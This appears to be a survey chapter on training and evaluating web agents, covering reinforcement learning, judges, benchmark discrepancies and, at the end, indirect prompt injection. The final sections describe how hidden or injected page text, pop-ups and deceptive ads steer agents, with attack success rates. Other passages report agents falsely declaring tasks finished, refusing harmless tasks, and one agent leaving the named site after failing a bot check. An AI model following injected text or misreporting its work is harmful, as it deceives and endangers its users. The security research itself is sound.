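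### Practising on websites

Reinforcement learning lets the model carry out whole tasks on its own. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduces 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of facts for each task and made easier tasks from parts of the longer checklists. The 1,167 test tasks use websites that don't appear in the training tasks.

Browsers limit how quickly training runs can be collected. In a simple system, a group of browsers moves in step, so every browser waits for the slowest page. WebGym lets each browser continue as soon as its own page is ready. With 64 processors, it collected 1,800 runs in 49 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for the simple system.

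The training rule is also simple. A judge gives each run a reward $R$ of 1 or 0 at the end, and the model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[R=1]\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{\le t}, q)\right]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has observed so far. This is imitation learning again, with the model's own successful runs as the demonstrations. Failed runs have no effect.

Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B this way under several settings. Each row below gives the highest success rate on the test set.

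| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% |
| Half the subject areas, mostly harder tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly harder tasks | 34.5% |
| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| All tasks in their natural mix (about 80% easy) | 38.2% |
| Natural mix, with fewer steps allowed per run | 42.9% |

Easy tasks worked well because there were many of them across many sites, whereas the harder tasks soon repeated. The researchers picked each peak using scores on the test set itself, which inflates the results, and the smaller differences could be noise. The total rise of almost 17 points is far too large for either to explain.

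Practice may also reduce the need for demonstrations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*OpenWebRL*, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 412 trajectories and then on about 2,200 practice tasks on live sites. It reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, well ahead of MolmoWeb's model, which had learned from hundreds of thousands of trajectories.

### Giving credit to the right step

A reward given only at the end of a run doesn't show which actions caused the result. If an agent mistakenly leaves the dropdown at two guests, then takes ten sensible actions and books the wrong room, all its actions get a reward of 0, including the sensible ones. If another run succeeds after a pointless detour, WebGym's rule reinforces the detour too.

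Bai and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They removed steps that left the screenshot unchanged, even from successful runs, which raised the peak from 33.0% to 34.5%. They also cut the step limits for easy, medium and hard tasks from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30, which gave the last gain in the table. They suggest that the shorter limits stop the model from learning from runs that succeed only after much wandering.

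Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same task. In GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which Yang and colleagues used for OpenWebRL, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the agent tries the hotel task eight times. In five attempts it chooses three guests and succeeds, and in three it leaves the dropdown at two and fails. Subtracting the mean reward, 0.625, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.484, gives each success an advantage of $+0.77$ and each failure $-1.29$. All eight attempts began by typing "Paris", and the effects on that action roughly cancel, since $5 \times 0.77 \approx 3 \times 1.29$. The agent chose three guests only in the successes, so that action becomes more probable.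 Real attempts differ in many ways at once, which makes the signal much noisier.

If all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The developers of NorthCUA, a family of computer-operating models released in November 2026, therefore ran each candidate task at least five times and kept the ones with mixed results (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026).

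UI-TARS-2 uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second model to predict the reward from any point in a run. An action earns credit if it leads to a better position than the second model predicted. At first, the predictions were often negatively correlated with the real rewards, so the developers trained the second model separately before using it. In their early comparison, PPO then earned higher and steadier rewards than GRPO, a simpler method that needs no second model.

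### When the judge is wrong

If the judge makes an error, the reward is wrong too. In an example from the supplement to *WebGym*, the agent had to list the food groups a diet programme bans and give the reason for each. It listed the groups but gave only general reasons. A judge that saw only the task description passed the run, while a judge with the checklist failed it, as a human did.

On 80 runs that people had also marked, the checklists made the judges more accurate, but they also made GPT-4o so strict that it rejected more good runs. Bai and colleagues accept this because, under their rule, wrongly rejecting a run only wastes it, while wrongly accepting one teaches the model to repeat a failure. Strictness does more harm under GRPO, where a good run that the judge rejects gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid what it did right.

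For open-ended web tasks, UI-TARS-2 judges its own runs from the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 runs with human labels, it scored 83.8 on F1, which falls when the judge passes bad runs or rejects good ones. It passed bad runs more often than it rejected good ones. The developers argue that this does little harm because a failed run still contains many correct steps, and they found no substantial sign of the model gaming the judge. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by training with a better judge. Reinforcement learning raised the model's Online-Mind2Web score from 83.7% to 88.2%, about 14 more tasks, and also raised its desktop and phone scores.

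A program that inspects the website's database avoids most of these errors, but researchers can't inspect the database of a real hotel chain. They also can't let an untrained agent practise on the "Pay" button, so BrowserForge's data contains no payments. Some groups therefore build copies of websites. In *Weblica* (2026), Kar, Bachmann and colleagues replay saved network traffic and have language models write new sites based on real ones. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes using GPT-5.2 to rebuild real sites, with scripts that reset the copies after each attempt.

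Such copies can be broken in ways that are hard to notice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 artificial sites and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 94.8%. An agent that practises on an impossible task gets a reward of 0 whatever it does.

### The gain from each stage

NorthCUA's developers trained its models from Qwen3.5 in stages and report scores after each one. The first stage, broad training, used over 100,000 trajectories accepted by a judge and about 40,000 examples of finding a control on a screenshot. The second used about 3,000 long trajectories whose results had passed a program's checks. For tasks that ordinary attempts couldn't finish, the harness saved the state of the software after each milestone so that later attempts could continue from there. Reinforcement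 learning then used about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks. The table shows success on the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, which checks outcomes on self-hosted sites.

| Model size (parameters) | After broad training | After long trajectories | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 54.9% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.4% | 68.0% | 70.4% |
| 397 billion | 69.1% | 69.6% | 73.9% |

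On web tasks, the long trajectories helped the smallest model most and the largest hardly at all, although they raised the largest model's desktop score by 10 points. Reinforcement learning added 2.4 to 4.3 points on web tasks. Each gain is small enough to be partly due to chance, but all three models improved on both web and desktop tasks.

### How training constrains the harness

A trained model depends on getting the kind of input used in its training, and it writes the kinds of actions it was trained to write. Tang and colleagues use exactly the same prompt in training and in use, with one action per reply. The most obvious risk is a mismatch in coordinates between the two, as in WebFovea.

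Smaller differences in how actions are defined can also cause trouble. In WebGym's prompt, the typing action clicks the box, enters the text and presses Enter, while in BrowserForge's it only clicks and types, and Enter is a separate action. If a developer put BrowserForge's model into WebGym's harness, typing "Paris" could submit the hotel form before the model had chosen three guests.

NorthCUA's harness drops old screenshots and summarises earlier steps to save space, so the final history of an attempt doesn't match what the model read at each decision. The developers therefore train the model on each reply together with the exact input that the harness sent at the time. This splits a long attempt into segments, which all share one advantage. The developers average the loss over the whole attempt, so an attempt with more segments doesn't count for more.

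Further training can change the format a model uses. Qwen3-VL-8B at first did slightly better with its official prompt (27.4%) than with one that asked it to keep notes in a memory field (26.2%). After reinforcement learning, it did better with the notes (34.5%) than without them (31.5%). *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a larger change. The developers added a small component to the 9-billion-parameter model so that it could pick an action and a control from a list without writing text. They trained this component, along with small adjustments to the language model, on about 226,000 recorded decisions. On 320 tasks that they chose from successful runs, the average time fell from 617 seconds to 267. But success on the full benchmark fell from 64.2% to 60.6%, and the harness now has to supply a list of controls at every step.

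## How is success on live websites judged, and why do the scores disagree?

The training gains above are percentages of completed tasks, so they depend on how completion is judged. Researchers use programs that check the result, language models that read the trajectory, and human reviewers, and these often disagree about the same run. Benchmarks also set very different tasks. In 2026, GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on one benchmark of live websites and below 10% on another.

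### Checking the result with a program

Researchers who host a website can inspect it after the agent stops and reset it before the next run. WebArena uses five such sites, including a shop and a forum, and each task has a check written in advance. A program compares the agent's answer with a stored one if the task is a question, and checks the final URL or particular elements on the page if the task is to change something.

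A stricter check reads the site's stored data. Yin and colleagues do this for the tasks on their altered websites, listing for each task the records the agent must change and the records it must leave alone. If the task is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read, the agent passes only if it makes those five changes and no others. On the hotel site, such a check could require exactly one new booking, in Paris, for three guests.

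A check written in advance misses successes its author did not expect. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and found that the programmed checks tend to report too few successes. The table shows the success rates that *An Illusion of Progress?* reproduces for a sample of WebArena tasks. The percentages are consistent with samples of 76 to 78 tasks per model.

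| Model | Human reviewers | WebArena's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Human reviewers scored Claude almost 22 points higher than Qwen, but under the programs' scoring Claude led by only one task. The programs were sometimes too lenient as well, since the reviewers judged about a fifth of the WebArena runs that the programs passed to be failures.

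WebArena-Verified is a version of WebArena with corrected tasks and checks. NorthCUA's scores come from this version, so they aren't directly comparable with older WebArena results such as AgentOccam's 43.1%.

A program that scores an agent on a live site can't access the site's stored data, so it must rely on what the browser receives. Mind2Web-Live, a set of about 100 tasks, checks whether the agent passes through "key nodes", such as a particular web address or button. If the site's owner changes the address or removes the button, the check stops working.

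Navi-Bench takes a similar approach but reads more of the page. Its developer, Yutori, sells a web agent called Navigator and describes the benchmark in *Introducing Navigator* (2025). For a task such as checking whether a restaurant has a table next Wednesday, a small JavaScript function reads the selected date, time and restaurant from the page as the agent works, then compares them with the request. The harness fills in the date when the test runs. Yutori criticises benchmarks that ask about availability on a fixed day, since the question can't be answered once that day has passed. The first version had only 100 tasks on five sites, and someone has to write and maintain the checks for each site.

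### WebVoyager

Most tests on live websites use an LLM judge, which needs no special code for each site. WebVoyager, with 643 tasks on 15 sites, was the most widely used of these tests in early 2025, and several developers had reported scores close to 90% on it.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley tested their suspicion that the tasks were too easy. They built an agent that writes one Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without ever using the website's own search, menus or filters. It succeeded on 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

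WebVoyager's judge was also unreliable. It reads all the screenshots and the agent's final reply, which sometimes describes things that never happened. When researchers compared the judge's verdicts with their own on runs by five agents, the two matched 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with o4-mini. Many of the errors were failed runs that the judge marked as successful. On Operator's runs, which often produced more than 100 screenshots, the judge became less accurate as the runs got longer.

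### How Online-Mind2Web works

The same researchers released Online-Mind2Web in April 2025, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They first checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated recordings. The final set contains 167 tasks from Mind2Web, 24 rewritten tasks, 34 from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new tasks. They left out vague tasks and sites that block agents with CAPTCHAs.

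The set grades tasks by the number of steps a person needed, with 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones (six to ten) and 74 hard ones (eleven or more). Each task starts on a given website, and the agent's instructions forbid Google Search. The simple search agent solved 22% of 100 sampled tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

For automatic scoring, the researchers built an LLM judge called WebJudge, which works in three steps:

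1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For "Find a hotel in Paris for three people", these would be the city and the number of guests.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps only those at or above a threshold. A screenshot of the dropdown showing "3 guests" should score high, and one of a half-loaded page should score low.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

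The second step keeps evidence from the middle of a run without overloading the model. An earlier judge that read only the last screenshot could miss, for example, whether the agent had set a filter. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final reply, because false claims in such replies had misled WebVoyager's judge.

With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of runs across six agents, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. The success rates are closer than the rate of agreement suggests because wrong passes and wrong rejections partly cancel out. For Operator, the reviewers passed 61.3% of runs and WebJudge passed 58.3%, a gap of nine tasks. But they disagreed on about 49 tasks, with WebJudge passing roughly 20 failures and rejecting 29 successes. WebJudge gives a fair estimate of an agent's overall score, but its verdict on a single run is much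 less certain.

### Results in 2025

For the main results, at least two people reviewed each run, and a third settled any disagreement. SeeAct, Browser Use, Agent-E and Claude 3.5's computer-use agent all scored between 28% and 31%. Claude 3.7's computer-use agent scored 56.3%, and Operator scored 61.3%. SeeAct had come out more than a year earlier, but the newer agents in the lower group did no better.

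Scores fell quickly as tasks got longer. Across the six agents, average success dropped by about 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks. Operator did well partly by exploring, and it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Most of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

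### From 61% to 97.7%

The benchmark's leaderboard, which the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State maintains, lists human and automatic scores separately. In *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, Kohli (2026) writes that more than one trained reviewer checks every run, and that a quality check and a final review follow. Reviewing all 300 runs costs $3,500, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, and part of the fee goes to the OSU group. Careerflow describes itself as an independent party with no stake in the outcome, though its customers are the companies whose agents it reviews.

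The table lists the best-documented scores. The 2025 scores come from *An Illusion of Progress?* and Yutori, and the two 2026 scores come from Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard.

| Agent | Year | Human review | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 2025 | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Operator | 2025 | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 2025 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2025 | 55.0% | 59.3% |
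| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2025 | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Yutori Navigator n1 | 2025 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 2026 | 97.3% | |
| Hark Handoff | 2026 | 97.67% | |

By August 2026, Handoff had taken first place with 293 of 300 tasks, one more than Navigator n1.5, a lead of less than half a point. Even with perfect judging, a score near 97% on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the order of the top two could easily reverse in another run.

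Yutori's results suggest how much judging can add to the disagreement between scores. In Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), the company's internal evaluation gave the agent 94.5%, and the official review later gave it 97.3%, a difference of about eight tasks. Yutori had no reason to be strict with its own agent, so the official reviewers were probably more lenient or better informed about what counted as success.

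People and WebJudge can disagree much more. Navigator n1 scored 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge, a difference of 42 tasks. WebJudge with o4-mini had shown signs of strictness earlier, when it passed 33.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena runs and people passed 55.1%. A strict judge also has more good runs to reject when an agent succeeds more often.

The choice of judge also changes the ranking. Human judges scored Gemini 2.5 fourteen points above Claude 4.5, while WebJudge scored Claude two points higher. Yutori took Claude's human-judged score from Google's announcement of the Gemini model but ran Claude again for the WebJudge score, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. In its own product, Yutori found Claude 4.5 to be the second-best model, behind Yutori's own, and it thinks earlier benchmark results underrated Claude.

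### Lists that mix different judges

Several websites collect Online-Mind2Web scores without separating them by judge. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026) put Browser Use's cloud agent first in April 2026, with 97.0%, a score Browser Use had calculated with its own judge. GPT-5.4 was second with 93%, which OpenAI reported without publishing its data. Human reviewers had not scored either agent for the official leaderboard.

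The lists also disagree about individual entries. Steel.dev gives 90.53% for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and the Agent Browser Protocol, while Browser Use gives 86% for the same agent. Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard lists the agent ACT-2 at 57.3% overall, with 81.9% on easy tasks, 54.5% on medium and 35.1% on hard, but Steel.dev gives the same four figures for an older version, ACT-1. Careerflow also places ACT-2 above an agent with 78.7%, which makes sense only if ACT-2's real score is higher. Someone probably copied the old agent's numbers into the new agent's row, so 57.3% is not a usable score for ACT-2.

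Part of the rise from 61% to 97% must reflect better models and harnesses. But the 300 tasks are public, and although the OSU group asks developers not to train on them, a developer can still study an agent's failures and fix the harness for each affected website. A score of 97% shows that agents can complete these tasks on these sites, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on websites that nobody has practised on.

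### Tasks that submit something

Most Online-Mind2Web tasks end once the agent finds something. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests tasks that end by sending data to the site, such as placing an order, applying for a job or booking an appointment. It has 153 tasks on 144 live websites.

To avoid placing real orders, the researchers block the last step of each task. A person first completes the task in the same recording set-up, and an annotator identifies the network request that would finalize it. When an agent's browser tries to send that request, the harness records its contents and stops it. All earlier requests reach the real site. The block worked in all 153 human runs and never stopped ordinary browsing. The researchers excluded tasks they couldn't make safe this way, and tasks that require a phone code or an identity document.

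The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the human recording, the agent's recording and the blocked request, and passes a run if the agent reached the same result as the human by any route. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Judging its own runs did not raise Sonnet 4.6's score, since the judge passed 33.3% of them and human reviewers passed 34.6%.

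All eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, with a 30-minute limit. The table shows the results from April 2026. A browser call is one use of the browser by the agent, such as a click or a look at the page.

| Model | Success | Median browser calls per run | Failed runs that hit the time limit (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
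| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not solved by any model. When they failed, GLM-5 often ran out of time, while GPT-5.4 usually stopped after a few calls.

The researchers read 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6, the best model, and labelled the reasons for failure, sometimes giving a run more than one label. Eight runs ran into anti-bot defences. Seven filled in most of a form correctly but stopped before submitting it. On a skincare shop, for instance, the agent put the right two products in the basket, reached the checkout and was halfway through typing the street address when the run ended. Five runs got stuck at a login or sign-up page, four chose the wrong version of a product,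 three went round in loops, and two entered made-up details.

Site defences can also lead an agent to change the task. GLM-5 was asked to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property site, but met a "press and hold" test to check that the user was human. It recognised the test, failed to get past it, and moved to another property site that had no such test. It did not submit an application on either site.

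On ClawBench, the eight models passed 215 runs, but only 111 of all 1,224 runs triggered the blocked request. At least 104 passes therefore came under a second rule, which accepts a run that the site stopped at an allowed point if the agent had done everything before it. This rule is reasonable when a site demands a payment card the agent doesn't have, but it leaves almost half of the passes without a final request that a program could check.

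The human recordings can also lead the judge to make mistakes. One task on a food delivery site asked for a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. Sonnet 4.6 put a 20-piece box in the basket, and the judge marked this as an error because the person in the recording had ordered two 10-piece boxes. Failing the run was still correct, because the agent never completed a valid order. In another task, the judge passed a donation form that contained an invented phone number.

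### Tasks that need an exact answer

*WebRetriever* (2026) has 1,550 hard tasks on 800 live websites and three test conditions, called protocols. The first requires the agent to navigate to the right place. The second also gives it written instructions for using the site. The third requires it to return one answer that a program or person can check exactly. Han's WebFovea entered the third protocol as a competition.

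The automatic judge NavEval decides whether the agent navigated correctly. According to Han, it looks at the network traffic, the pages the agent opened, its actions on them and the last screenshot, and its verdicts match those of human experts in 91.2% of cases. It uses more evidence than WebJudge, which reads only actions and screenshots, although the two judges' figures come from different runs. NavEval doesn't check the answer, and a main finding of *WebRetriever* is that reaching the right page is a poor predictor of whether the agent completes the task.

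Five agents have human-checked scores on both Online-Mind2Web and the third protocol. Han lists the WebRetriever scores.

| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | WebRetriever, third protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, Gemini 2.5 | 69.0% | 21% |
| Anthropic's agent, Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 16% |
| SeeAct, GPT-4o | 30.7% | 6% |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | 30.0% | 11% |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | 28.0% | 9% |

Every agent scored at least three fifths lower on WebRetriever than on Online-Mind2Web. The models and the kind of judge were roughly the same, so the tasks are the most likely cause. In the original Online-Mind2Web review, people judged the actions and screenshots but didn't grade the agent's final answer. An agent that opened the right table but misread a number could pass that review, but it would fail on WebRetriever. WebRetriever also covers many more sites, in several languages and from more specialised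 fields.

The best agent on the list, Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Opus 4.8, scored 47%. Han's agent, using the older Opus 4.6, scored 57 in the competition, but on 100 different hidden tasks, so the two scores don't show which agent is better. Exact answers also go out of date. By the time Han tested the agent, some of the 100 published answers no longer matched the websites.

### The same task on a normal and an altered site

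Comparing benchmarks can't show which feature of a website causes an agent to fail, because the tasks, sites and judges all differ. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues avoided this problem with BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven websites that they host themselves. Each agent does every task twice, once on the normal site and once with a single obstacle added. The request and the check of the stored data are the same both times.

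The obstacles imitate real faults. Some change the content, for example by adding a phishing email to an inbox. Others scramble stored dates, make the server return an error, or cover part of the page. Each obstacle must be one that a competent user can notice and get around.

| | Normal site | Altered site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% |
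| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% |
| People, first attempt (140 tasks) | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| People, second attempt (140 tasks) | 80.7% | 75.0% |

The six agents lost 22.9 points on average, while people lost 10.0 on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task immediately. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figures cover fewer tasks and the agents were limited to 40 actions. Still, the strongest agent was only a few points behind people on the normal sites and more than 20 behind on the altered ones.

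In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The most damaging obstacle was a false confirmation, where the site shows a success message but saves nothing. Agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this obstacle. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an Amazon-style order, received a false confirmation and finished at its fifth step without opening the order to check.

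Across the benchmark, between 54% and 85% of the altered-site runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. A hotel company or a user who relied on the agent's report would often think a booking existed when it didn't. But real websites rarely confirm something they haven't saved, and Yin and colleagues deliberately gave every task an obstacle. So the drop of 22.9 points measures how well agents recover from faults, and their success would fall by less in ordinary use.

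Each agent also failed 40% to 68% of the tasks it had solved on the normal site. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because agents sometimes fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. The difference in average success avoids this problem because chance failures affect both conditions.

### GPT-5.4 on five benchmarks

GPT-5.4 has scores on five of these benchmarks, so it is useful for separating the causes of the disagreement. Westworld, the second benchmark in the table, is a set of simulated shops and travel sites that the company Halluminate built to test purchases and bookings. Yutori published the first three scores, though the Online-Mind2Web score came from OpenAI.

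| Test | How it was scored | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | OpenAI did not disclose its method | 92.8% |
| Westworld, simulated sites | program | 86.0% |
| Navi-Bench v2, mostly live sites | program | 68.0% |
| BreakingWeb, normal sites, page as text | stored data | 61.3% |
| BreakingWeb, altered sites, page as text | stored data | 35.1% |
| BreakingWeb, normal sites, screenshots only | stored data | 10.2% |
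| ClawBench, live sites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% |

The harness has the clearest effect on scores. On BreakingWeb's normal sites, GPT-5.4 completed 61.3% of tasks through Browser Use and 10.2% from screenshots in BrowserGym, with the same tasks and scoring. On Princeton University's leaderboard page *Online Mind2Web*, the differences are smaller, and the better harness depends on the model. GPT-5 scored 42.3% in SeeAct's harness and 32.0% in Browser Use's, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct's and 40.0% in Browser Use's. All four scores are far below the 97% that Browser Use reported in 2026 for its own product, which used a newer harness with tools for writing code.

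The automatic judge accounts for very little of GPT-5.4's low ClawBench score, since human reviewers passed 8.5% of its runs, only two points more than the judge did. Judging might account for more of OpenAI's 92.8% score. WebJudge and human reviewers differed by 14 points on Navigator n1, so OpenAI's undisclosed judging method could have shifted its score by a similar amount in either direction. Even a shift that large would leave it far above the ClawBench score.

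The need to submit data doesn't fully explain the gap either. GPT-5.4 completed 86% of the tasks on Westworld, which are largely purchases and bookings. But Westworld's simulated shops have no defences against bots. On ClawBench's real sites, such defences caused more of Sonnet 4.6's sampled failures than any other single problem. Online-Mind2Web avoids many of them because its developers removed sites with CAPTCHAs. Some companies now sell browsers designed to get past these defences, and Browser Use advertises its own as the "stealthiest". On a site with strict defences, a score can depend as much on the browser as on the model.

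GPT-5.4 often stopped before defences could affect the result. Its median ClawBench run made only four browser calls, and the agent itself ended 85 of 153 runs. ClawBench reports that some agents refuse harmless tasks with real consequences, such as submitting an application, on safety grounds. Its counts of how runs ended don't separate these refusals from cases where agents gave up for other reasons. A developer might raise GPT-5.4's score considerably by changing the prompt or the harness, without changing the model.

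Scores also depend on the age of the model tested. The newest models in the ClawBench and BreakingWeb tests date from the spring of 2026, so their scores may understate what later models can do. The closest thing to a direct comparison is on WebRetriever's list, where Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with the later Opus 4.8. Opus models are also larger and more expensive than Sonnet models, so part of the 31-point gain may come from size rather than release date.

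## What happens when a page contains text meant to mislead the agent?

Most of the obstacles Yin and colleagues added to their websites imitate ordinary faults. A page can also contain text that someone wrote to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for.

Text on a page can mislead a web agent because the harness puts the user's request and the page into one prompt, which the model reads as a single sequence of tokens. The formula for the loop gives the request and the observation separate symbols, $q$ and $o_t$, but nothing forces the model to treat them differently. If a review on the hotel site contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it.

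Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines it as instructions in outside content influencing an agent, although their source has no authority to direct it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's input. In the indirect kind, the user is honest, and the attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the attack to the lack of any reliable boundary between instructions and data in the prompt.

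An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. A form may ask for dates with the day first, or require the user to accept the terms before continuing, and the agent has to comply to finish the task.

### Text that no visitor sees

An agent that reads a page's structure can receive text that a person looking at the page would not see. White text on a white background appears as ordinary text in the accessibility tree, and an ARIA label can give a button a different name from the caption on the screen. A harness that works from HTML may also pass on text that the page hides with `display: none`. A user watching the browser would notice nothing odd until the agent acted.

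A screenshot doesn't show this hidden text, but it does show reviews, advertisements and pop-ups, and anyone who can write those can include text directed at the agent.

### Possible harms

The agent may click the wrong element. In an example from *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026), a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a dishonest seller's text steers the agent to a copy. The agent may also enter data in the wrong place, such as a card number in a field the task doesn't need.

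A misled agent may also abandon the task or leave part of it out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents. In one scenario, a marketing email contains text meant to make the agent mark an urgent message as read and omit it from a summary. The user would receive a normal-looking summary and have no reason to check it.

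The damage depends on what the agent can access and do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Studies define attacks differently. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* assumes website owners are trustworthy because attacking customers would damage their reputation, and it excludes false content that would also fool a person. Other studies include fake pop-ups and deceptive advertisements, and some let the attacker control the whole page, so attack success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

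### SecureWebArena

In *SecureWebArena*, Ying, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 330 tasks in copies of six kinds of website, including a shop and a forum. The agents received screenshots with numbered marks and a list of the marked elements. Two of the six attack types came through the user's request and the other four through the page. The table shows how often attacks on three of the models achieved the attacker's goal.

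| Attack on the page | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up over the page | 96.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Advertisement that looks like part of the site | 66.7% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| Confusing visual elements | 30.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Injected text | 36.7% | 23.3% | 20.2% |

Across all nine models, pop-ups misled the agents 77% to 100% of the time, and injected text misled them 0% to 47% of the time. Agents routinely have to respond to pop-ups to use a site at all, which may be why pop-ups fool them so often. Each percentage is based on about 30 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

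Aguvis, a model trained to operate interfaces, scored 0% on injected text, but that doesn't show it resisted the attacks. Every scenario contains an attack, so an agent that misunderstood the injected text or couldn't carry it out would get the same score as one that recognised it and refused.

### The same model in different harnesses

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, designed their test to separate these two cases. For each attack, they built a harmless task that needs the same interaction. If the attack tries to cause an unsafe download, the harmless version removes the malicious content and simply asks the agent to download the file. An agent that avoids the unsafe action but completes the harmless task has defended itself. An agent that fails at both counts as incapable, and the researchers leave that case out. With $A$ successful attacks and $D$ defences,

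$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{A}{A+D}, \qquad \text{defence rate} = \frac{D}{A+D}$$

The 505 attack tasks consist of 160 harmful requests from the user, 158 prompt injections and 187 deceptive page designs. A script in each page recorded clicks and submitted text, so the results didn't depend on the agents' own logs. The researchers ran each of six harnesses with seven models, using the harnesses' default settings.

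The attacks succeeded in 32.6% of cases overall and in 33.5% of prompt injection cases. The table shows defence rates for all three kinds of attack.

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 57.5% | 69.0% | 57.7% |
| Browser Use, text | 60.9% | 73.2% | 66.2% |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 64.5% | 74.9% | 65.9% |
| Agent-E | 83.8% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
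| Skyvern 1.0 | 61.9% | 91.6% | 78.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 42.9% | 77.6% | 58.0% |

With GPT-4o, the defence rate is almost 41 points higher in Agent-E than in Skyvern 2.0. Results varied by less than two points on average across three repetitions of the benchmark with two of the models, so a gap this large isn't noise. Agent-E ranks first with GPT-4o but third with Claude Opus 4.5, so the best harness depends on the model. A statistical model that allowed for repeated tasks showed clear effects of the harness, the language model and their combination.

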